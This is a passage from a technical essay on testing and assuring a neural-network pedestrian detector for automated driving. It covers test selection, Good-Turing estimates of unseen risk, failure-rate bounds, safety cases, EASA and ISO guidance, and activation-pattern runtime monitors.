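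Output-based guidance suits the pedestrian detector less well. If the detector misses a child, it draws no box, and its output looks the same as for an empty street. In a simulator, however, the search could favour scenes in which the car stops closer to the child, regardless of activity inside the network.

Input diversity is another rival, and it requires no access to the tested network. *Fuzzing the brain* cites a 2023 study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who found that a measure called geometric diversity was more strongly related to finding misclassifications than neuron coverage was. A separate image network first turns each image into a list of features, which forms one row of a matrix A. The score is

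GD = det(A Aᵀ)

and grows as the rows become less alike. Two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, while two with the features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.36. The measure has the same weakness as other descriptions of the input: two images can look different in ways that don't matter to the detector.

A tester can also use the network's own uncertainty. If a classifier gives its classes the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, a simple score is

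uncertainty = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a score of 0.62, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.04. The tester labels the inputs with the highest scores first. Scoring takes almost no extra computation because the network already computes the probabilities. However, it can miss inputs on which the network is confidently wrong, such as an image of a half-hidden child that the network classifies as background with a probability of 0.98. An unusual activation in an earlier layer might still flag that image, so the two signals could complement each other.

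None of the comparisons above compares uncertainty with coverage on natural failures. Guo and colleagues cite a replication study by Weiss and Tonella, *Simple techniques work surprisingly well for neural network test prioritization and active learning*, which is a good reason for any such comparison to include signals that take little compute.

Byun and colleagues' latent-space coverage beat random choice on unaltered images for steering networks, but not for digits. This is some encouraging evidence, but the method relies on a separate autoencoder, so the result does not show that filling gaps in the tested network's own activations would help.

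### An experiment on natural failures

To settle the matter for the pedestrian detector, a team would have to compare the methods on real road images that nobody has altered:

1. Record new drives within the operational design domain, and keep one frame from each encounter.
2. Fix the list of gaps, the definition of a failure and the number of frames per method before labelling anything.
3. Let each method choose the same number of frames. The methods should include random choice, uncertainty, input diversity, the named operating conditions and activation gaps.
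4. Have people label all the chosen frames without knowing which method chose them.
5. Count the failures for each method, and also count how many different causes they have and how severe they are.

The test needs many frames because natural failures are rare. Suppose the detector fails on 3 percent of randomly chosen encounters, and the team wants to know whether choosing from activation gaps raises this to 4.5 percent. The team needs about 2,500 frames per method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. It would expect to find about 75 failures with random choice and about 112 with the gaps. With 500 frames per method, it would expect 15 and about 22, a difference that chance could easily produce.

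A higher failure rate in the gaps would not show that activations add anything to a description of the scene, because the frames there may just be darker and contain more half-hidden people. The team should pair each of these frames with one from outside the gaps that has the same light, weather, distance and degree of concealment. If the network fails equally often on both groups, the team could find the same failures by searching for those conditions, although the gaps may have first drawn attention to them.

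A second control would repeat the search with a copy of the detector whose weights are random. Unusual images can produce unusual activations even in a network that has learned nothing. If gaps in the random copy lead to just as many failures, the method works by finding unusual images and doesn't depend on what the detector has learned.

The team can first run a trial that takes less work, using a failure it already knows about. If the detector often misses wheelchair users at night, the team removes all such images from a test set, lists the gaps again and checks whether searching unlabelled recordings for inputs that fill those gaps finds more images of this kind. It should repeat this for several kinds of failure and several retrained copies of the detector, since one success could be luck.

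If selecting inputs by activation gaps finds more failures than selecting at random, but no more than selecting by uncertainty, the team should compare the failures found using gaps with those found using uncertainty. If they are mostly the same, the team can select by uncertainty and skip recording activations. If the gaps lead to failures where the network was confident, which selecting by uncertainty would miss, it is worth dividing the labelling budget between the two methods.

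## Estimating how much operating risk the gaps carry

Even a team that divides its labelling budget well will leave gaps. Suppose 2,000 regions on the pedestrian detector's list still have no test. A region the car enters every minute adds as much to that count as one it will never enter, so the count doesn't measure risk.

### Why a list of gaps is not a risk

The risk from all regions together is

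risk = sum of pᵢ × rᵢ × sᵢ over all regions i

Here pᵢ is the probability that the next operational input falls into region i, rᵢ is the share of inputs in that region on which the system fails, and sᵢ is the average harm from such a failure. The result is the expected harm per input. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) defines risk the same way in describing how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road.

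Suppose 1,999 of the 2,000 gaps contain only noise patterns that no camera on the road will record, so their pᵢ is zero. The last gap contains images of half-hidden children at dusk. One frame in 10,000 falls there, the detector fails on a fifth of these frames, and each failure has a severity of 1,000, compared with 1 for a needless hard stop. This gap contributes 0.0001 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 0.02 to the risk. Filling the other 1,999 gaps would shorten the list by 99.95 percent without reducing the risk.

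Activation data supply none of the three factors. They show which region each frame falls in, but a region's frequency in the data depends on the collection method. A test set with many staged dusk scenes makes dusk look common. Measuring failure rates requires correct answers, which activations don't contain, and the evidence so far gives little reason to treat a rare activation as a likely failure. Severity depends on things outside the network, such as the car's speed and whether another sensor also detects the child.

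In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate the first two factors but not severity. Their main example is a network that classifies points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. They estimate each cell's probability by smoothing the density of the recorded points, so an empty cell near recorded points also gets some probability. To estimate a cell's failure rate, they draw random points from it and compare the network's labels with the correct one.

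Nobody knows the right label in an empty cell. Zhao and colleagues use the label the network gives most often there, assuming the network does better than guessing. If the network gives the same wrong label throughout the cell, this method estimates a failure rate of zero. The grid is also impractical for images, because dividing each pixel's values into just two ranges would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells for a 28-by-28 image.

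### The Good-Turing estimate

A team can't easily estimate pᵢ for each region it has never observed, but it can estimate the total for all of them. This total is the unseen mass, the probability that the next operational input falls into a region not yet observed. Alan Turing developed the estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953:

unseen mass ≈ f₁ / n

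Here n is the number of inputs in the sample, and f₁ is the number of singletons, which are regions that contain exactly one of those inputs.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain the formula by leaving out one frame at a time. The left-out frame would have been a new discovery if no other frame in the sample falls in its region. The share of frames that are alone in their region therefore estimates how often a further frame will be new. Strictly, the calculation applies to a sample with one frame fewer, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

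*STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", brought the method to software testing. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest use the number of species they have caught only once to estimate what they have missed. In Böhme's version, each test input corresponds to an insect, and its species could be the path it takes through the program. The framework applies to fuzzers, which automatically generate huge numbers of test inputs. Böhme evaluated it on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

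The estimate applies only to the source that produced the inputs, and the probabilities in that source must stay roughly constant. Many fuzzers break this condition because they reuse inputs that led to new paths. In one run on an image-processing program, Böhme used the first ten minutes to forecast that the tests would have executed 71.7 percent of the code after fifteen minutes, but they had executed 83.3 percent.

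For the pedestrian detector, the sample therefore has to come from ordinary driving, without the tests aimed at gaps.

### A worked example for the detector

Suppose the team records 10,000 operational frames, each from a different encounter, and treats them as independent. Forty regions contain exactly one frame, so the unseen mass is about 40/10,000, or 0.4 percent. The team can therefore estimate, without any labels, that about one new frame in 250 will land in a region it has not observed.

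Böhme also adopts formulas from ecology that forecast the effect of collecting more data. Let f₂ be the number of regions that each contain exactly two frames, and suppose it is 15. There are then at least about f₁²/(2f₂), or 53, unseen regions. With 53 unseen regions, another 10,000 frames would lower the unseen mass to about 0.19 percent. If there are more, the unseen mass would fall more slowly.

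The Good-Turing estimate doesn't measure failures in the regions that the team has already observed. To bound those, the team labels 3,000 fresh operational frames that fall into observed regions, and the detector passes on all of them. If its true failure rate there is x, the probability of m independent tests without a failure is (1 − x)ᵐ. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, start from the same expression. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of x at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

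x = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

If 3,000 tests all pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent. If the rate were higher than that, 3,000 passes in a row would occur less than one time in twenty.

The cautious assumption for the unseen regions is that every frame in them fails. The total is then

0.004 × 1 + 0.996 × 0.001 ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 percent per frame. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, build a similar sum for obstacle detection on freight trains. They add up the probabilities of the image classes in which the network is known to miss obstacles, then add the probability of all classes not yet found, as if the network missed an obstacle in every one.

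That assumption accounts for four fifths of the detector's 0.5 percent, and a simpler test can avoid it. To get 3,000 frames in observed regions, the team has to draw about 3,012 at random, because about 12 will land elsewhere. If it also labels those 12 and finds no failure, the bound of 0.1 percent applies to all operational frames, and the team doesn't need the regions. The unseen mass is therefore most useful when the team can't draw its tests at random from operation, for instance because it tests in a simulator that contains only known situations.

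### The same frames with different regions

The team could have divided the activations more finely or more coarsely. The next table uses the same 10,000 frames for each division and keeps the 0.1 percent bound for observed regions.

| Division | Regions seen once | Unseen mass | Total if every unseen frame fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2 | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Original | 40 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Fine | 900 | 9% | 9.1% |

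The highest total is about 76 times the lowest, although the network and the road are the same in every row. More extreme definitions of a region widen the range further. If the whole activation space is one region, the unseen mass is zero. Ma and colleagues' 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 activation patterns, so treating each pattern as a region would give an unseen mass of nearly 100 percent.

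None of these estimates is wrong. They differ because each measures how often a frame will land in a new region, but defines the regions differently. The same problem occurs with text. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping by syntax puts paraphrases in separate groups, which raises the number of groups seen once and therefore the estimate.

The division that matters for safety is one in which all inputs in a region have about the same chance of failure. Nobody knows that division in advance, so the team should choose several divisions before counting singletons and report the result for each.

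The team can also measure how often the detector fails on unseen frames instead of assuming it fails on all of them. Suppose it uses the fine division and records about 3,300 new frames, enough for 300 to land in regions that none of the first 10,000 reached. If the detector passes on all 300, the upper bound on its failure rate in those regions is about 1 percent. Their contribution to the estimated risk drops from 9 percent to 0.09 percent, and the total drops from 9.1 percent to about 0.18 percent. With the original division, the team would have to record about 75,000 new frames to find 300 in unseen regions.

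### Sampling error

The estimate of 0.4 percent would also vary if the team recorded another 10,000 frames. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derive the average squared error of the Good-Turing estimate, which for large samples is approximately

(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

With 40 regions seen once and 15 seen twice, the square root of this is about 0.08 percentage points, so a rough 95 percent range for the unseen mass is 0.24 to 0.56 percent.

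This also affects the total of 0.5 percent, which adds an estimate to an upper bound. To get a total with about 95 percent confidence, the team can use a 97.5 percent upper limit for each part. These limits are about 0.56 percent for the unseen mass and 0.12 percent for failures in observed regions, so the total rises to about 0.7 percent. This increase is modest compared with the effect of redrawing the regions.

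The small error depends on using the observed counts to stand in for their true averages. In the worst case that Rajaraman and colleagues consider, the typical error for 10,000 frames is about 0.8 percentage points. A strict guarantee is weaker still. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites one that holds for any distribution, with probability at least 1 − γ:

error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

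For 10,000 frames and 95 percent confidence, this allows an error of 5.1 percentage points, more than twelve times the estimate. Reducing the allowed error to 0.1 percentage points would take about 26 million independent frames.

Newer estimators can reduce the error. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), for example, develops one with less bias and uses a search procedure to find others with a lower squared error. But their estimates still depend on the regions, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can be accurate relative to the size of the unseen mass for every possible distribution. This limit matters when the unseen mass is tiny. An estimate of 0.001 percent could be a hundred times too low even though it is off by only about 0.1 percentage points.

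The estimate also can't be divided among individual gaps. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that existing error ranges for the unseen mass cover only the total. Children at dusk might account for half of the 0.4 percent or almost none of it.

### Blind-spot mass

A region with one frame counts as observed, although one example is little evidence. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore set a minimum number of examples, the support threshold τ. The blind-spot mass is the probability of all states with fewer examples than that:

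B(τ) = sum of pᵢ over all states i with fewer than τ examples

A state plays the same role here as a region. With τ = 1, the formula gives the unseen mass. Pal and colleagues mostly count examples in the data used to train or calibrate a model, but the formula also works for a test set.

The risk-weighted form multiplies each probability by a weight wᵢ for the consequences:

B*(τ) = sum of pᵢ × wᵢ over the same states

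This is the risk sum with a failure rate of 1 in every blind state and 0 everywhere else.

The researchers' example is a wearable sensor that recognises movements. They set the threshold at 150 and give falls a weight of 1, climbing or descending stairs 0.6, and walking 0.2. Forward and backward falls each account for 122 of the 1,674 recordings, so each contributes 0.073. Walking contributes nothing because its 307 recordings exceed the threshold. The researchers present the weights as illustrative, but the probabilities are also unrealistic. Falls make up nearly 15 percent of the recordings because somebody chose to record that many, while a person wearing the sensor would spend almost no time falling.

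Their main finding is that about 95 percent of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples. They found this both in the movement data and in 275 hospital admissions, where the states were diagnosis codes. They conclude that machine learning in use generally has thin coverage.

The figure depends heavily on how finely the states are divided. With 14 activities as states, a public dataset of 1,533 movement recordings has an average of 110 recordings per state. Adding the sensor's tilt produces 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement produces 78, with an average of 20 recordings each. Blind-spot mass rose at each step. The 95 percent figure comes from the study's other movement dataset, which was divided even more finely, so its agreement with the hospital figure is weak evidence of a general law.

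The samples are also small. In the hospital data, 95 percent means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that occurred at most four times. In a sample of that size, a diagnosis must account for about 1.8 percent of admissions before we would expect five cases. With 10,000 admissions, 0.05 percent would be enough. The 95 percent figure therefore reflects the sample size as much as the variety of illness.

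The paper presents blind-spot mass as a Good-Turing method, but its reported results use plug-in frequencies, which set each state's probability to its share of the sample. A state that never occurs in the sample gets a probability of zero, so the plug-in value of B(1) is always zero. In the detector example, the plug-in value of B(2) is 0.4 percent, the share of the 40 single frames. The Good-Turing value is 0.7 percent because it also includes an estimate for regions with no frames. Plug-in frequencies generally make blind-spot mass too low, so this fault did not inflate the 95 percent.

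Pal and colleagues also derive what they call an accuracy ceiling:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in supported states + B × accuracy in blind states

This equation holds for any division into two groups, and it gives an overall accuracy only once someone assumes a value for accuracy in the blind states. Suppose B is 95 percent and accuracy in the supported states is 99 percent. Overall accuracy is then about 5 percent if the model is always wrong in blind states, 52 percent if it is right half the time, and 97 percent if it is right 97 percent of the time. Neural networks often handle inputs that differ from their training examples, so assuming the model is always wrong in blind states is usually far too pessimistic. A team has to test the model in those states to know which figure is close.

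### A probability model of the operating conditions

The estimates above are based on probabilities from recordings. Wiesbrock proposes writing the probabilities into the description of the operational design domain instead. The description starts as an ontology, a structured list of possible objects and conditions and the values each can take. Engineers add how often each value occurs and how conditions influence one another, such as how the season affects temperature. An algorithm then computes a probability for every combination of values.

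A test result depends on the mix of inputs. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 percent accuracy. Another reverses the numbers and measures 86 percent. With the actual proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7 percent.

Under the model, a program draws test cases according to their probabilities, and each test is a Bernoulli trial, a random event with two outcomes, pass and fail. Standard statistics then gives the number of tests a team needs. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the lower rate that the developers expect to achieve. The number is

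n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

where a and b depend on how often the team is willing to reject a good system and accept a bad one. Suppose p₀ is 0.1 percent and p is 0.05 percent. If the team accepts a 20 percent chance of rejecting a system at the better rate (a = 0.84) and a 5 percent chance of accepting one at the limit (b = 1.64), it needs about 20,000 tests.

The zero-failure bound reached 0.1 percent with only 3,000 tests, but it allows no failures. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent would get through 3,000 tests without a failure only about 22 percent of the time. The larger test allows a few failures, so a good system is much more likely to pass.

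A team can also use the model to reweight results from tests whose mix of conditions doesn't match operation. Suppose a detector fails on 8 of 8,000 daytime tests (0.1 percent) and 20 of 2,000 night tests (1 percent). The raw failure rate is 0.28 percent. If the model estimates that 5 percent of driving happens at night, the weighted rate is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.15 percent. Tests aimed at gaps can be included in this estimate only if they are typical of their group, unlike scenes staged to be difficult.

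Wiesbrock's approach provides the factor pᵢ, which is missing from activation data, before the system is in use. However, mistakes in the model directly affect the result. If wheelchair users at night are ten times as common as the engineers believe, their part of the risk is ten times as large as estimated. The model also assigns no probability to conditions that nobody included, so the team should compare it with real recordings wherever possible.

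### Correlated frames

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that certificates based on such estimates state the conditions under which they hold. For cameras on a road, independence is the condition most likely to fail, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene.

Suppose the team's 10,000 frames come from 1,000 encounters with ten frames each, and all ten frames of an encounter fall in the same region. No region then contains exactly one frame, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. If the team keeps one frame per encounter and finds 60 regions that contain exactly one frame, the estimate is 60/1,000, or 6 percent.

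Pananjady and colleagues show that more data may not fix this. In their example, a sequence jumps to a random region on 1 percent of steps and otherwise stays where it is. If there are far more regions than steps in the sample, the estimate averages at most 1 percent, while the true unseen mass is at least 75 percent.

They leave out a window of neighbouring frames along with each frame, then check whether that frame's region appears in the remaining frames. The window has to be longer than the time the sequence takes to become nearly independent of its past. The squared error is roughly proportional to that time divided by the number of frames, so if scenes take 100 frames to change, 10,000 frames are worth only about 100 independent ones.

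Correlation also weakens the zero-failure bound. If 3,000 frames come from 100 encounters, and the detector passes either all or none of the frames in each encounter, the team has in effect run 100 tests. The upper bound is then about 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

Failures tend to cluster. Salako and Zhao describe how a system's inputs can drift into a set of conditions that cause failures and stay there for some time. In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they examine a protection system for a nuclear power plant and find that assuming independent tests can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

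They propose that assessors state how much they doubt that outcomes are independent, then consider every set of prior beliefs that fits what they know and use the least favourable one. Surprisingly, a long run without failures can then give less confidence than a run with a few. If outcomes tend to repeat, even an unreliable system can produce a long run of successes. A few isolated failures are evidence against such repetition, which makes the remaining successes stronger evidence of reliability.

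### Changing conditions

All these estimates assume that future inputs will resemble the sample. Suppose the detector misses everyone on an electric scooter, and scooters appear in 0.01 percent of frames. The team will probably see no failure in 3,000 tests, and the bound of 0.1 percent is correct. If a scooter rental company then opens in the city and scooters appear in 1 percent of frames, the same car's failure rate rises to ten times the bound.

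A team can watch for such changes by continuing to count the frames that land in new regions. If the first sample gave an unseen mass of 0.4 percent, about 40 of the next 10,000 independent frames should do so. If 200 do, the conditions have probably changed, and the team should collect a new sample rather than rely on the old bound.

### Rare events with severe consequences

A rare event can dominate the risk and still be absent from the sample. Suppose one kind of failure occurs in one frame in a million and has a severity of 10,000, while another occurs in one frame in a thousand and has a severity of 1. The first contributes ten times as much risk, but a sample of 10,000 frames has only a 1 percent chance of containing it.

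Direct testing becomes impractical at such rates. Wiesbrock gives the example of a requirement that a train miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. The system in the example misses people with light skin far less often than this limit allows, but people with dark skin twice as often. If both groups are equally common, the average just about meets the requirement. Checking each group separately with the zero-failure bound would take about 300 million failure-free tests per group.

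Werling and colleagues call trying to prove a finished vehicle safe only by driving it the "approval trap". They reduce the data needed by testing components separately. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to establish the same figure.

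The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If thick fog or heavy spray disables at least two of them in one encounter in 10,000, that alone is about nine times the calculated probability of failure. A thousand encounters would probably include no such case.

### Regions that mix safe and unsafe inputs

Böhme argues that if no input has failed so far, the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next one will fail. Böhme divides each region into inputs that pass and inputs that fail. With no failures yet, all the failing parts are unseen, so the division doesn't change the number of regions seen once.

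This estimate works on average over many samples, but it can mislead a team that has only one sample. Suppose all 10,000 frames fall into five large regions, and the detector fails on one frame in 10,000. About 37 percent of such samples contain no failure. In those samples, no region occurs just once, so the estimate is zero while the true failure rate is 0.01 percent. The team also needs the zero-failure bound, which is about 0.03 percent for 10,000 labelled frames.

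Zhao and colleagues treat mixed regions more cautiously. If a cell contains inputs with different correct labels, they set its failure rate to 1. They expect such cells to be very rare when the cells are small enough. However, a detector's activation regions may often contain both images with a pedestrian and images without one, so the same rule could bring the estimated failure rate close to 100 percent.

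A correct bound on a mixed region's failure rate can still hide a complete failure for one group. Suppose wheelchair users make up 0.01 percent of the frames in a region, and the detector misses all of them. There is about a 74 percent chance that 3,000 random tests in the region include no wheelchair users. In that case, the team would find no failures and correctly conclude that the region's failure rate is below 0.1 percent. To detect the problem, the team has to test wheelchair users as a separate group.

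## Judging when the testing is sufficient and reporting what remains

The engineers who tested the pedestrian detector give their results to an assessor, who decides whether the results justify putting the car on the road. Developers in safety-critical industries usually present such results as a safety case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building one for a machine-learning component. The top claim of the safety case is that the component meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it, in a defined environment. In one example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify the pedestrians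 on or near the crossing in their correct positions. Engineers then turn this into a measurable requirement, such as that the box the detector draws around a pedestrian is at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the pedestrian.

These requirements concern the detector's output, so a list of activation gaps can't show that the detector meets them, but it can support narrower claims about the testing.

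| Claim | What a gap analysis contributes |
|---|---|
| No image in the test set puts the outline unit between 0.5 and 2.5 | Direct evidence, for one trained network |
| The team found these regions, examined each one and recorded a decision | Direct evidence, if the records are complete |
| The tests include half-hidden people at dusk | A hint, which the labels of the test images can confirm |
| The tests include every kind of situation in the domain | Nothing beyond the regions that the team defined |
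| The detector is safe in its domain | Very little without failure rates, severity and the behaviour of the rest of the car |

*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents a safety case for a driving network as a tree of goals. The top goal is that the network functions correctly, assuming the software and hardware have no faults. Its subgoals cover data preparation, training, testing and operation. One data goal is that the collected data cover all operating scenarios, and the evidence for it is k-projection coverage of named conditions. For the operation goal, the evidence comes from a monitor in the car that uses activation patterns.

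Their example also shows why an assessor needs to know which coverage criterion a percentage is based on. Six motorway photographs, described by five conditions, cover 6 of the 72 full combinations (8 percent) but 32 of the 57 pairwise combinations (56 percent).

### Why coverage works for ordinary software

Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, explain what an assessor learns from coverage in ordinary safety-related software. Testers derive tests from the requirements and record which code the tests execute. If every test passes but some code never runs, either the requirements omit something the program rightly does, the program does something unnecessary, or a test is missing.

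Suppose the tests never execute a line of code that switches off automatic braking above 200 km/h. The developers can read the line, work out why the tests missed it, and then write the missing requirement, delete the line or add a test. Ashmore and Banks identify four properties that make this possible and find that neural networks have none of them.

| Ordinary software | Neural networks |
|---|---|
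| Has a complete set of requirements | Solve open problems, for which nobody can write complete and verifiable requirements |
| Developers can break the requirements down into small parts | Developers can break them down only partly, and never far enough to program from them directly |
| Behaviour closely follows the structure of the code | The link between activations and behaviour is indirect and poorly understood |
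| Tools can measure coverage efficiently | Highly optimised hardware may not make the activations of single units available |

The first row has exceptions. If engineers train a network to reproduce an existing table of advice for pilots, that table is a complete specification. But the comparison fits the pedestrian detector well. No requirement mentions the outline unit, and nobody can tell by inspecting the network whether the unit's empty band serves a purpose, or delete the band if it doesn't.

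Ashmore and Banks conclude that neuron coverage can't give the confidence that coverage gives for ordinary software. Ashmore had co-written a 2019 paper proposing coverage criteria for neural networks, so this is not an outsider's verdict. They still see five uses for the measures:

- deciding whether more training data would be worth collecting
- comparing the training and verification data from the network's perspective
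- generating additional inputs
- choosing between networks that perform about equally well
- monitoring the network in operation

The evidence favours the second use, because Ren and colleagues found that coverage can reveal when a test set is mostly near-copies. It is harder to justify choosing the network with the higher coverage, since high coverage did not guarantee robustness in the study of 100 image classifiers.

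### What regulators and standards ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, gives detailed guidance on coverage in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. Developers should describe the operational design domain by parameters and their ranges, and have experts review them. Before they declare verification complete, they should confirm that:

- the test data cover the whole domain, "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness"
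- they have evaluated performance for all pairs of the domain's parameters
- they have checked across the whole domain that disturbances such as sensor noise do not make the output unstable

These objectives concern data and operating conditions, not neurons. The objective for pairs resembles k-projection coverage with k = 2, except that evaluating performance takes many images per pair.

EASA also suggests looking for holes in a dataset. Developers can divide the parameter space into boxes and count the data points in each. They can also use principal component analysis to reduce the data to two or three dimensions, then look for empty areas in the plot. This is much like searching for low-activity regions, except that the points represent the data rather than the network's response to them.

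The guidance doesn't specify the required level of completeness. Stefani and colleagues, who require an ODD coverage score of 100 percent, point out that the process for demonstrating completeness is also undetermined. They describe a case study by EASA and Collins Aerospace in which engineers judged coverage by looking at the data's distribution. An assessor should therefore ask who chose the level of completeness, and when.

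Aviation guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. It had also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, Bailey (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply those specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal in a summary of its work for a conference in September.

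ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends the existing vehicle safety standards to AI. ISO released it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is a step short of a full international standard. It includes clauses on structuring the safety argument, categories of evidence and refining the definition of the input space. According to BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), one objective is to specify the AI system's limitations over its input space and report them to the developers of the surrounding system. That report should include any gap that the detector's team can't close.

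The specification gives an assessor little to compare a coverage score with. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* notes that the specification contains no AI-specific verification methods or metrics, unlike the German application rule VDE-AR 2842-61. Parasoft, which sells testing software, says teams may depart from traditional methods that don't suit AI, such as structural code coverage.

ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). A developer who cites neuron coverage would have to explain why coverage supports the safety claim. AMLAS, whose first version dates from February 2021, is guidance and has no legal force. Its stages include data management and model verification, and a gap analysis could provide evidence for both. Each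 stage ends with a written argument that states its assumptions and uncertainties.

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI systems, lists measures based on a neural network's internal activations: neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage (ISO/IEC, 2020). As a technical report, it provides information and doesn't require anyone to use these measures.

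Coverage of operating conditions has more regulatory weight. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from a company that sells tools for this purpose, describes UN Regulation 185 as the first to make manufacturers prove coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) for certification. Manufacturers must prove it with test scenarios that have stated metrics and targets, not with miles driven. The regulation applies to automated driving, not driver assistance, so it would not apply to a detector that only supports a human driver.

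### When to stop testing

The limit on acceptable risk has to come from an analysis of the whole vehicle. Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already translated this limit into error rates for the AI component. In their view, nobody has done so for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road.

Once the detector's team has such a limit, it can write down a stopping rule before the final round of tests. For example, testing may stop when:

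1. Every required combination of named conditions has its required number of images.
2. Every activation gap on the list has a written decision, even if no test has filled it.
3. In a fresh sample of ordinary driving, the share of encounters that land in new regions is no higher than the team assumed in its risk estimate.
4. The upper bound on the failure rate, from tests that the team has not used before, is below the limit.

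High coverage can't compensate for not meeting the limit on failures. Stefani and colleagues explain this with Voas's model from ordinary software testing. To reveal a fault, a test has to execute the faulty code, the fault has to corrupt the program's state, and the corruption has to reach the output. Covering a region achieves only the first.

The team also has to report how many versions of the network it tested. Suppose it tests ten retrained versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, and gives each a fresh set of 3,000 independent frames. The chance that at least one version passes on all its frames is about 40 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single version. An assessor who sees only the successful version would think the evidence much stronger than it is.

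### What to do with gaps that stay open

The team can narrow the operational design domain so that the gap falls outside it. EASA allows a machine-learning component to have a smaller domain than the system around it, for example with stricter weather limits. The rest of the system, or a person, then has to handle the conditions that the component's domain excludes.

Narrowing the domain works only if the car can detect when it is leaving that domain. A light sensor can detect an unlit road, so the car can hand control to the driver there. But the team can't exclude half-hidden children at dusk, because the car would have to detect the child before it could apply the exclusion. The team could instead exclude dusk altogether, or make the car drive more slowly past parked vehicles in poor light. Similarly, a language model's developers can block questions about drug interactions only if a filter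 can detect them.

If the excluded situations are too common or important to give up, the team can collect more data, but it should first find out why they were missing. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a kind of animal missing from the training data because the specification left it out. Adding pictures of that animal would help the network, but the team should also correct the specification and look for other omissions. When it then divides the new recordings between training and testing, it has to keep all the frames from one encounter in the same set.

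Some gaps will remain because the situations are too rare to record or nobody has thought of them. The team can watch for these by monitoring the network in operation.

### Monitoring activation patterns on the road

In operation, nobody supplies the right answer for each frame, so a monitor can't check directly whether the detector is wrong. The one in nn-dependability-kit instead checks whether the network's activations resemble any from training. It works as follows:

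1. Choose the units to monitor, and write each unit's activation as 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off.
2. Run the training data through the network and record the pattern of ones and zeros for each input.
3. Store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that a program can search by following one branch per unit.
4. In operation, compute the pattern for each new input and look it up in the diagram.
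5. If the pattern is not there, warn that no similar training example supports the network's decision.

Suppose the monitor covers four units and the training data produced the patterns 1100, 1110 and 0011. A new frame produces 1010, and the monitor raises an alarm because that pattern is not stored. But 1010 differs from 1110 in only one unit, and the difference may be harmless. The team could therefore accept any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most one unit. This would raise the number of accepted patterns from 3 to 13 out of a possible 16. With a tolerance of two units, the monitor would accept all 16 and never raise an alarm.

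A higher tolerance thus reduces false alarms but lets more failures through. The next table uses invented figures to show the effect for a larger monitor. The car has 10,000 encounters, and the detector fails in 30 of them.

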